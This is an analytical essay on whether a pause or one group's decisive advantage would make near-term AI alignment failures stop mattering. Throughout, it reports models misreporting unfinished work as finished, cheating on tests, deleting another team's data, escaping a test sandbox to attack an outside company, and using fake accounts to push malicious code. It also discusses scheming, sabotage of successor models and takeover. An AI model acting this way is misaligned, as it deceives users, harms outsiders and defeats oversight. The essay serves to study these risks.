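# Would a pause before superintelligence, or a decisive advantage for one human group, make near-term alignment failures stop mattering?

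## Why might near-term alignment failures stop mattering?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. A near-term alignment failure is a case where a present or soon-expected system pursues something else. These failures can arise because developers train modern models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well, and the developers then find out through testing and use what sort of system they have made. For example, a coding assistant might get a good score by altering a failing test until it passes and then reporting the bug as fixed, leaving the user with a broken program.

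Researchers worry about near-term alignment failures largely because AI keeps getting more capable. A tendency that wastes a user's afternoon today might cause people to lose control over their future if it appeared in a system that runs a laboratory or an army. On one view, though, today's faults need not matter in the long run. Present systems are too weak to seize power, and the dangerous period of AI development might end before flawed systems do irreversible harm, either because people halt development or because one group of humans becomes strong enough to set the terms for everyone else.

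### Good behaviour and the motives behind it

An AI system is apparently aligned when it behaves well in tests and ordinary use, which may or may not reflect the motives that would guide it elsewhere. For comparison, a house sitter who is aligned with the family wants the house kept in good order, as they do, and so brings the plants indoors on the first cold night although nobody mentioned frost. But if a sitter waters the plants every morning in view of a camera, the family can't tell from the recordings whether the sitter does it for the sake of the plants or because of the camera.

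A scheming AI behaves well in training and tests in order to gain power later for a hidden long-term goal. It is like a house sitter who does flawless work for three summers to get the combination to the safe. A fitness-seeking AI wants to score well in training and evaluation, or to be deployed, instead of doing what people intended. It is like a sitter who has no interest in the safe but wants a five-star review, and so waters the plants that appear in the photographs and lets the ones in the attic die.

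In *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains how training could produce either a fitness-seeker or a schemer. Training strengthens whatever leads to a high score, or reward, so any motive that reliably brings high scores can survive it. Wanting the reward is one such motive. A schemer also scores well, but as a means to a distant goal, so it must also reason that it should seek high scores only while doing so serves that goal. Training never exercises that condition, so Mallen suggests that it might fade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

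The difference between fitness-seekers and schemers matters to anyone who hopes to outlast near-term alignment failures. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen points out that many fitness-seekers would be easy to satisfy, would care only about the current task, and would probably reveal themselves early, since that task is their only chance to get what they want, whereas a schemer can wait. Mallen still expects fitness-seekers that far surpass humans to pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

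### Superintelligence, pauses and dominance

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Joe Carlsmith, who in 2025 began a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, adds two qualifications. The definition excludes tasks that leave no room to outperform the best humans, such as tic-tac-toe, and a system can qualify even if it is far less powerful than the most powerful AI that anyone could build.

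A pause is a deliberate halt or cap on building more capable AI, by one developer, one country or many. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts that in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shifted that year to seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Smaller pauses are also possible. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) describes how a developer ahead of its rivals can "burn" its lead by spending the spare time on safety, or can drop out of the race, though neither step stops other developers.

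A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Mateusz's 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis). The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may require being safe from every present and future attack. A country that could ruin its rivals does not have this advantage if they could ruin it in return.

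Dominance and pausing overlap, because a group with a decisive advantage could shut down its rivals' projects and then develop AI as slowly as it liked. Carlsmith places the ways of restraining AI worldwide on a spectrum, from every country joining voluntarily to a single country having enough power to impose restraint on the rest. People who write about AI risk use "pivotal act" to mean a single large action, usually taken with AI's help, that stops anyone from building dangerous AI afterwards.

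Both routes are supposed to end the critical risk period, the time during which AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe and nothing yet reliably prevents it. Many writers call this the "acute risk period", but some use that term more broadly. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* includes nuclear war in its definition, under which the period ends only when humanity has spread so far across the stars that no single act could destroy everyone. The critical risk period could end much sooner, through a lasting halt or effective defences.

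### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. While AI systems are weak, their alignment failures do little lasting harm.
2. The harm that such failures can do grows with the systems' capability and with time.
3. Where systems now behave well, their good behaviour decays slowly enough to last through the critical risk period.
4. A pause, or the dominance of one human group, ends the critical risk period before the failures become catastrophic.
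5. What comes afterwards does not inherit the faults.

Therefore near-term alignment failures do not matter in the long run.

The argument depends on the order of two dates. Let F be the day a fault first does irreversible harm, and E the day the critical risk period ends. People outlast the faults if E comes before F. Premises 1 and 2 imply that F is some way off, because on this view the danger grows with capability. Premise 3 implies that F will not move closer as a result of well-behaved systems starting to behave badly. Premise 4 implies that E will come, and early enough. Premise 5 is needed because a group that stops its rivals and then builds superintelligence with the help of faulty systems has only delayed F.

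The argument depends on Premise 2, even though that premise is also a warning. If weak systems could do as much damage as strong ones, there would be no point in stopping at weak systems. The words "and with time" pose a difficulty for the argument's supporters, because a world that halts at a fairly high level of capability lives with imperfect systems for as long as the halt lasts. Premise 3 claims less than it first seems to, since it requires systems to behave well only for a limited period.

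The most detailed version of the pause route is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario also called Plan A, which its forecasters recommend rather than predict. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He argues that today's systems are slightly misaligned, but people can easily get useful work out of them. Systems at the level of top human geniuses would be closer to being dangerous, but perhaps would not work against people at every turn. So the governments stop at that level, confine the systems to guarded data centres, use their labour to repair alignment, and only then go on to superintelligence. Alexander's case depends on the guards rather than on the systems' good character. This relaxes premise 3 considerably,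 because behaviour may decay as long as the guards can catch the result.

The dominance route has no comparable detailed plan. Mateusz credits the spread of the idea that America should race for decisive AI mostly to two 2024 essays: Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Mateusz reads both essays as being about how the United States can make its values prevail. The argument that dominance would make near-term alignment failures stop mattering also assumes that a winner with no rivals left would be free to slow down and fix its own systems.

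### What "stop mattering" can mean

A near-term alignment failure could stop mattering because the flawed AI system is permanently retired before the flaw causes harm, or because someone fixes the flaw first. If the system is only paused, the flaw can still cause harm when the system is restarted, like a faulty boiler valve left unrepaired over the summer.

Faults in AI could stop mattering in three ways. They might never cause a catastrophe, either because they prove too mild or because people never build the kind of system in which they would be deadly. People might repair them in time. Or people might only postpone the harm, leaving the faults in place for whoever resumes development. The five-premise argument's conclusion is about the long run, so postponement alone does not support it, and something else has to happen before October.

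Much of the disagreement about pauses comes from switching between these meanings. A halt alone postpones the failures, while Plan A uses the halt to allow time for repair. It is less clear what happens if the repair fails. According to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the plan permits the pause to continue indefinitely while alignment remains unsolved, which would make the postponement nearly permanent. Alexander thinks an agreement under which nothing got done for fifty years would probably collapse. Dominance raises the same question, because defeating a rival does not change the valve.

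### Avoiding the problem instead of solving it

Near-term alignment failures could stop mattering even if nobody solves alignment. Carlsmith defines failure on alignment as a loss of control in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. He counts every other outcome as a non-failure, and solving alignment is only one kind of non-failure.

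A civilisation avoids the problem if it does not build superintelligent AI agents. An agent is a system that acts on its own in pursuit of goals. Carlsmith wrote that the world was avoiding the problem in this sense, "though perhaps, not for much longer". A civilisation handles the problem if it builds such agents and keeps control, but can safely use them only within limits, such as for mathematical research or under very tight confinement. It solves the problem if it builds them, keeps control and can safely use their main abilities.

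So a world that pauses has avoided the alignment problem without solving it, and it has not failed, though it may miss the main benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith calls a safe world without those benefits "costly non-failure" and a safe world with them "victory". A world that avoids the problem could also reach victory, at least in principle, because people might get most of the benefits from narrower systems, from AI only somewhat better than humans, or from enhanced human minds. Carlsmith hopes for victory and would accept costly non-failure if necessary. It is unclear whether anyone can sustain costly non-failure, since a world that merely has not built superintelligence yet still faces the threat of losing control.

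Solving alignment in this sense would not by itself end the critical risk period either. One developer might have a safe superintelligence while a rogue system is already loose elsewhere, or while less cautious rivals hold most of the power. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes solving alignment from near-term safety, which means no loss of control for roughly the first few decades after superintelligence arrives, and from permanent safety, which means no loss of control ever. Postponement could provide near-term safety. The claim that today's faults will never matter comes close to a claim of permanent safety, and Carlsmith is wary of aiming for that because he sees it as an attempt to control the future too tightly.

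Avoiding alignment failure also doesn't guarantee a good future. A totalitarian regime that kept its superintelligence under control and used it for oppression would not have failed on alignment by Carlsmith's definition. The five-premise argument has the same gap, since its conclusion that certain faults in machines stop mattering does not cover what the people in charge of the machines would do.

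### Which premise each camp rejects

Premise 1 looks false to people who think present systems already misbehave in ways that matter. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), finds that they behave worst on large tasks that are hard to check, and much safety research consists of such tasks. Some optimists reject premise 2 because they expect developers to learn from each failure and fix faults as fast as capability grows. Against premise 3, Mallen argues that a single copy of a model could adopt an ambitious goal during use and spread it to other copies, so good behaviour at release is a poor guide to later behaviour.

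Different critics dispute the two halves of Premise 4. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* and other critiques of pausing argue that a pause would confine alignment research to weaker models, make a sudden jump in capability more likely, and drive development underground or into laxer countries. Mateusz doubts that a state could gain a decisive advantage soon enough to justify the effort. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises the related worry that early AI would be strong enough only for sabotage and surveillance, and that trying to gain an advantage this way could fail or escalate to nuclear conflict.

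Premise 5 is the one that troubles people who fear hidden failures. Although Kokotajlo advocates pausing, he warned in the interview Rodriguez and Cox published that a misaligned system smart enough to understand its situation might hide the fault until hiding it no longer served a purpose. If it did, developers could carry the fault through every test and into later systems.

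## How misaligned are today's models, and does their weakness keep us safe?

Two safety researchers who know Anthropic's Claude models well have described today's AI in nearly opposite terms, though they disagree less than those terms suggest. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He would find it a close call whether to prefer the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical human. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called current systems "pretty misaligned". Neither believes that today's models are secretly pursuing a long-term goal. Hubinger was mostly writing about what the models seem to value, and Greenblatt about what happens when someone leaves them to do a large, difficult job on their own.

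Premise 1 could be true even if Greenblatt is right about the models, because it only requires that the failures of weak systems do little lasting harm.

### Unfinished work presented as finished

Greenblatt worked mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, the models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. They tended to skip the trickier parts, especially where nobody would notice at a glance. On very hard tasks, they often cheated without making this clear in their reports. For some groups of tasks, Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

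Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could switch between jobs instead of waiting for each to end, and so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote a plan that included testing the changes. It then wrote new versions of most of the program's functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added no interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because they were checking the old, unchanged code. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

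When Greenblatt asked how things worked, the model did not mention the missing parts, but when asked outright whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not. Greenblatt then told it to remove the old versions. It did only part of the job and again did not report that the work was incomplete.

The honest answer to a direct question is somewhat reassuring, since a fault found this easily takes little effort to correct, but the user has to know what to ask. In another case, Greenblatt had several copies of a model separately try to raise a score, then had another copy merge their methods, one of which was blatant cheating. The merging copy identified the cheating as soon as Greenblatt asked about it but had not flagged it before, and Greenblatt had already spent time tuning a mixture that included it. Copies that Greenblatt assigned to review other copies' work were also much more likely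 to miss cheating when their instructions didn't specify what kind to look for.

Greenblatt guesses that training rewarded work that looked successful to its human or automated graders, and that the models picked up a jumble of habits that make their work look that way. This is close to fitness-seeking, though less coherent.

This evidence comes mostly from Greenblatt's own experience, which is unusual. Greenblatt often leaves agents to run unattended for long periods on work near the limit of their abilities, and expects people who closely supervise a model on ordinary programming to see much less misalignment. It is also not always clear whether a fault reflects misalignment or incompetence. For example, Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it reached the limit on how much text it could process at once, which may be a clumsy way of avoiding a real problem. Even so, Greenblatt fears that handing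 safety research over to such systems would go badly, because the faults are concentrated in work that is hard to check.

### How the forecasts are faring

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. Both forecasts assume tasks that are as hard for the new models as Greenblatt's tasks were for the old ones. Greenblatt thought similar faults would very likely persist on work that is hardest to check, such as questions on which human experts disagree.

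Eight months later, some of the best public figures on cheating come from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured how often the agents cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

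| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four models that anyone can download had cheating rates between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences among the lowest rates mean little, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the large differences are meaningful. Some of the most capable models available cheat least, so a model can be highly capable without cheating heavily. The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 also suggests that a developer can cut the rate quickly.

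These results favour Greenblatt's 70% forecast but don't settle it, because Gray Swan tests every model on the same ordinary tasks, whereas the forecast is about tasks that get harder as the models improve. Models also seem to behave better alone than in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

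In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in The Wall Street Journal that the model was more capable than OpenAI's earlier ones but did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, which is very close to Greenblatt's complaint. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. About two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test.

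With four months left, the 70% forecast looks on track where a test can catch the cheating. The 45% forecast looks less likely to come true, because a leading developer's newest model was getting worse at honest reporting as recently as September.

### What weak systems have done so far

Most of the harm on record is small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving AI agents, which an AI classifier sorted by severity. About 79% involved no real damage or a loss the user could recover, and 3.4% (121 reports) involved irreversible or critical harm, though "irreversible" can mean something as minor as a lost file. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance. None of the reported harm is close to the lasting harm to humanity that Premise 1 is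 about.

The more worrying cases come from cybersecurity tests, in which developers ask a model to break into a practice target. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped the sealed environment of one such test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

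Claude Mythos 5 also went beyond its instructions when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

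AISI has since run such tests in full simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of that model before its public release, again without its cyber safeguards. GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studies how close these systems were to doing something people could not undo by looking at "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without the knowledge or control of the people responsible for them. Some cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* were nearly as severe as what an agent would have to do to start a minimal rogue deployment. Keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down appeared well beyond the agents' abilities. Premise 1 holds up on this evidence, although weak systems have already harmed outsiders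 who never agreed to take part in a test.

### A safeguard that wears off

An AI system might fail to cause a catastrophe because it has no inclination to, because safeguards would stop it, or because it is unable to. Anthropic's risk reports draw on all three reasons. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from the company's misaligned models as very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

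METR reviewed that judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but redacted nothing.

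This is close to an expert endorsement of premise 1. If the models' weakness keeps the risk low, then their faults do matter less while they stay weak. But that weakness is a poor basis for confidence about next year, when models may be more capable, because the low risk now doesn't show how more capable models will behave.

METR's other work indicates that this safeguard is weakening and that people might not notice when it has gone. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were not hard enough to show the limits of its abilities. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger that AI might take over AI research, agreed that catastrophic risk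 from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. However, it found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to such research were also getting harder to measure.

Better behaviour could make up for some of this. Expected harm is roughly the number of tasks people give to AI, multiplied by the share that go wrong and the average damage when one does. Going from Opus 5's cheating rate to Opus 5.5's cuts the share that go wrong by a factor of about 3.4. If people then gave the newer model twice as many tasks and each failure did twice as much damage, the expected harm would still rise. The Decoder reports a similar warning from AISI that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become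 more capable, even if the rate stays constant, partly because stronger models might find methods that are harder to detect.

The calculation also assumes gradual change. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that its models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

### Can developers learn from each failure?

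Developers might repair the faults before the safeguard wears off, but Hubinger is less optimistic about this than his praise for current models suggests. He thinks developers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems. People can still read a record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. Misaligned models tend to reveal their misalignment in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and researchers can draw out bad behaviour with invented scenarios. If alignment only requires training away faults that are this easy to detect, Hubinger expects developers to succeed, much as engineers got steam engines to work. But he thinks the problem could be as hard as the Apollo programme.

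One reader replied that alignment is easier than people expected, because developers can fail many times and recover. If a bridge falls, engineers apply the lessons to the next one. On this view, progress is smooth and new models are very expensive, so no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, and each failure will happen while people can still correct it. An aligned model can also help supervise its slightly smarter successor, which can then do the same for the next one.

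Hubinger agreed that one new model was unlikely to be able to take over the world directly, but he worried that it might not need to. Developers will probably use each model to help build the next, and a misaligned one could shape its successor to serve its own goals and leave the takeover to that more capable system. The sabotage might be as simple as reversing a plus or minus sign in some experiments. Hubinger added that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems.

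They also disagreed about whether supervision gets harder at each step. Hubinger argued that AI progress is exponential, so each model surpasses the previous one by a wider margin. Another participant answered that combined benchmark scores have risen in roughly a straight line, and that progress looks exponential only in certain units, such as the length of the tasks that models can complete. The answer depends on which unit best tracks how hard it is to supervise a smarter system, and neither side could show which one does.

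The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is a good example of what the optimists have in mind. OpenAI's tests revealed the faults, the company withheld the model, and its next major release did well on an independent test. This approach will keep working only if people notice the failures, know how to fix them and survive them.

The evidence on whether people would notice misbehavior is mixed. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, and in 5 of them the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case, but only if someone was doing it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. *An alignment assessment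 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. A much wider scan of about 481 million records then found nothing else as serious.

Asking the models is less reliable than Greenblatt's experience might suggest. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* covers AISI tests in which all five models took forbidden shortcuts and afterwards admitted doing anything wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its cheating figures as minimum estimates, because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

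In the same exchange, Hubinger said it was quite plausible that developers would be able to tell that a model was misaligned but have no good way to fix it. If they trained the model to stop setting off the detector, it might learn to avoid detection while staying misaligned. Vaid found a smaller version of this difficulty in teams of agents, most of which copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

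Survival is the hardest condition to test in advance. Engineers can learn from a bridge collapse, and nobody has to cross the next bridge until inspectors have approved it. But a failure that ended human control would leave no one able to use the lesson. The optimists therefore need every fault that could be fatal in a strong system to appear first, recognisably, in a weaker one. The failures of 2026 fit that pattern, since the systems involved were bad at hiding what they did and too weak to resist correction. Those failures provide much less evidence about a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist.

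## When does the critical risk period begin, peak and end?

METR found that agents could not yet keep a rogue deployment going against a determined effort to stop it, so the critical risk period had barely begun in 2026, if at all. People who hope to outlast today's alignment failures also need to know how quickly the risk will rise and whether it will ever fall.

### Why the danger might peak and then fall

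Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about AI safety strategy, thinks the danger will probably be greatest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. His argument is about the "safety tax", the amount people need to invest in safety to stay safe while building a technology of a given power. Progress in most technologies has little effect on people's ability to make that investment. Better solar panels, for example, don't help people do research or sign treaties. AI might help with both, and AI systems will probably do most of the research on both AI capabilities and AI safety eventually.

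Cotton-Barratt argues that the tax starts low because a system about as smart as a human has few ways to threaten humanity's survival. It could try to build its own base of power, perhaps with the help of a crime syndicate, but it would be competing with criminals who already use AI. It could try to become a leading AI laboratory, but it would have to hide a large organisation and enormous computing power. Or it could operate inside an existing laboratory and secretly steer the work. This would be difficult if the laboratory was looking for it, since the AI would have to hide what it was doing from everyone and the laboratory could switch it off at any time.

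The tax is also fairly low once the technology matures. The first designs for a mind that thinks usefully and safely may need a lot of supervision, but later designs should need less. By the time anyone approaches strong superintelligence, moderately superintelligent systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of supervising smarter systems. People will also share a clearer picture of which technical paths are dangerous, so they will more easily agree to avoid them.

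In the middle, the systems are strong enough to do enormous harm and the theory is unfinished. Uneven automation makes this worse. While humans do most of the research, no field can get very far ahead of the others. Strong superintelligence could speed up every field, so the balance between them would depend on how people chose to divide the computing power. Before then, there may be a stage when AI has mastered some kinds of research but not others. Cotton-Barratt suspects that it will master capabilities research before safety research, partly because capabilities are easier to score. A developer can count how many programming problems a model solves, but has no comparable way to measure whether a plan to control a superintelligence is sound.

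Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture. The low initial risk depends on laboratories watching for parasites, and the incidents of 2026 suggest they sometimes do this badly. The later fall in risk is more doubtful. One reader gave only a 30% or 40% chance that a superintelligence trying to do what its developers wanted would, by default, be good enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophic philosophical mistake. The reader's evidence was that models had improved much more on questions with clear answers than on questions without them.

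The fall also depends on getting past the peak, because moderately superintelligent systems are supposed to do the work that lowers the tax. If those systems inherited the habit of presenting unfinished work as finished, they might report that the tax had fallen when it had not.

### The sweet spot before the peak

If people can only stop once, the best time may be shortly before the peak. Carlsmith calls this period the "AI for AI safety sweet spot", when the most advanced systems are capable enough to greatly improve humanity's ability to deal with the alignment problem but cannot take power, given the precautions in place. Plan A's halt at the level of top human geniuses is an attempt to stop in this period.

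Besides alignment research, Carlsmith thinks AI could make computer networks harder to break into, watch for rogue systems, forecast risks, or help rival countries verify that each is keeping an agreement. He sees two feedback loops competing. In one, capable AI helps build more capable AI. In the other, people use AI that is still safe to improve their safeguards, which then let them safely use the next, more capable AI. If only the first loop speeds up, AI will soon be too capable to control.

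Suppose governments will tolerate only a few years of restraint. If they use those years too early, humans will have to do nearly all the safety work with the help of weak AI systems. If they wait too long, the systems they rely on could already be capable of taking over. The best time is in between, when they could put a large AI workforce on safety work and a badly motivated AI in it could not do anything fatal.

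In what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", which follows the sweet spot, AI systems could take power and people are relying on them to choose not to. The situation is worse if a few systems could take power without much coordination, or if there are many ways to take it, because a system would then need stronger scruples to reject them all. Carlsmith suspects that anyone who builds superintelligent agents will eventually have to enter the spicy zone, since restricting what such agents can do probably won't be enough alone. Any near-term alignment failures that persisted until then would matter a great deal.

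Better precautions can extend the sweet spot. If AI secured the world's important software, for example, a system would have to be much more capable to break out and seize the computers it needed. The sweet spot may also begin earlier for some tasks than for others, because AI might be able to help negotiators before it can do original alignment research.

Carlsmith doubts that people can count on having a sweet spot. Any system capable enough to transform safety research may also be capable enough to take over, or AI development may cross the gap between the two in a few months. Even with enough time, people might not get useful safety research, because they can't tell good research from bad or because the systems sabotage it. MIRI's leaders, at least in early 2024, wanted humanity to stop trying to solve alignment at its current level of intelligence. They hoped to enhance human minds first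 and leave the problem to those smarter people.

Carlsmith also questions whether pausing early would leave less capacity to pause later. An early pause might make a later one easier, because governments would have practised cooperating and would already have inspectors and monitoring equipment. He writes that developers who race towards danger while promising to stop at the last moment "justifiably invite skepticism".

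A critic on the forum where the essay appeared objected that its categories describe the debate about AI better than they describe AI. In particular, Carlsmith treats capability as a single scale. Real systems are uneven, as Carlsmith acknowledges, and this matters for the sweet spot because a model might be superhuman at hacking while still a mediocre judge of alignment research. It would then become dangerous before it could help much with alignment.

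### How much would a three-year window be worth?

In a 2025 introduction to the dangers of superintelligence, MIRI claimed that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. Several readers replied that this is historically inaccurate. Chess programs could give human players a decent game in the mid-1960s but took about 40 years to become far better than any human. Go programs took about eight years to make the same progress. A defender of MIRI's essay admitted that the wording was exaggerated but stood by what he or she saw as the important point, that skilled humans are nowhere near the top of the range of possible ability.

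The readers who objected thought the argument depended on the speed of the climb. If AI stayed near human level for several years, the world would be very different from today's by the time superintelligence arrived. Nearly everyone would see that AI was a huge deal. Researchers could study human-level systems to find out when serious misalignment appears, and use them for safety research and to guard more capable systems. One of these critics thought a three-year window made an AI takeover about three times less likely. Another gave about a 60% chance that AI systems would not scheme until somewhat after they had overtaken top human experts at nearly everything. The same critic gave about a 35% chance that this would hold and that people would also have enough time to hand alignment work over to AI successfully.

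MIRI's side did not think a three-year window would change the conclusion. One participant said the hopeful scenarios all seemed far-fetched and would tend to fail together, so adding up their chances would overstate the odds of a good outcome. The participant also saw no reason to expect AI to speed up safety work more than capabilities work, or to think that less work remained on safety than on capabilities.

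Another made the case by analogy with raising a dragon in a city. The owner can learn a lot while the dragon is small, but will eventually have to rely on those lessons when it is big enough to burn the city down, however slowly it grew. If two dozen things change as it grows, and the owner has seen early signs of twelve and foreseen six more, the other six will still come as surprises.

A critic replied that two situations can differ in ways that don't matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. So the argument needs a specific reason to expect safety methods to fail just when AI becomes able to take over. The critic agreed that such a reason exists if the AI is already working against people, because it would then behave well until it was strong enough to win.

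The value of the window therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems scheme. Three years is a long time to fix a visible fault, such as cheating on tests. It helps much less against a system that hides its aims until it can act on them, unless people use those years to invent a way to detect such a system. The estimate of a threefold reduction was also a personal judgement, with no published calculation behind it.

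### What would end the period?

Otto Barten, who works on reducing existential risk, agrees with Carlsmith that one safe system is not enough while others can still build a dangerous one. The period ends only when nobody can build such a system, or when it could no longer do irreparable damage if they did. Barten sees three ways to get there:

- an aligned AI carries out a pivotal act;
- governments restrict access to the necessary hardware or data, worldwide and for as long as the danger lasts;
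- defence gets so far ahead of attack that aligned systems can reliably protect everyone from unaligned ones.

Barten favours regulation, because laboratories no longer seem to be planning pivotal acts and because he expects attack to beat defence. One commenter challenged the second reason, arguing that an aligned AI with a head start could build a vast industrial base using resources in space, find flaws in the world's software before an attacker did, and mass-produce protection against biological weapons. A misaligned AI that arrived later would then be hopelessly outmatched, even if it was equally clever. Barten answered that the public would find such an expansion terrifying and might not permit it for a long time, and that an AI really aligned with people would have to respect that.

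If the commenter is right, the first aligned superintelligence more or less ends the period through its lead. On Barten's view, the period lasts until governments end it. A third possibility is that many smaller improvements in security, monitoring and regulation gradually end it, rather than any single act. Carlsmith prefers to think about it this way.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd considers what could happen if we solve alignment but nothing else. Herd expects the first powerful AI systems to follow their owners' orders. As more groups obtain systems that can improve themselves, each owner has to worry that another will order its AI to hide, build up its strength and attack. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to betray the others although all would do better by cooperating, but here there is only one round and the first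 to betray probably wins. The world has so far survived nine countries having nuclear weapons, and Herd thinks it could survive a handful of governments having superintelligence for a while. But more ethical owners will hesitate to attack, so the least ethical owner is the most likely to attack first.

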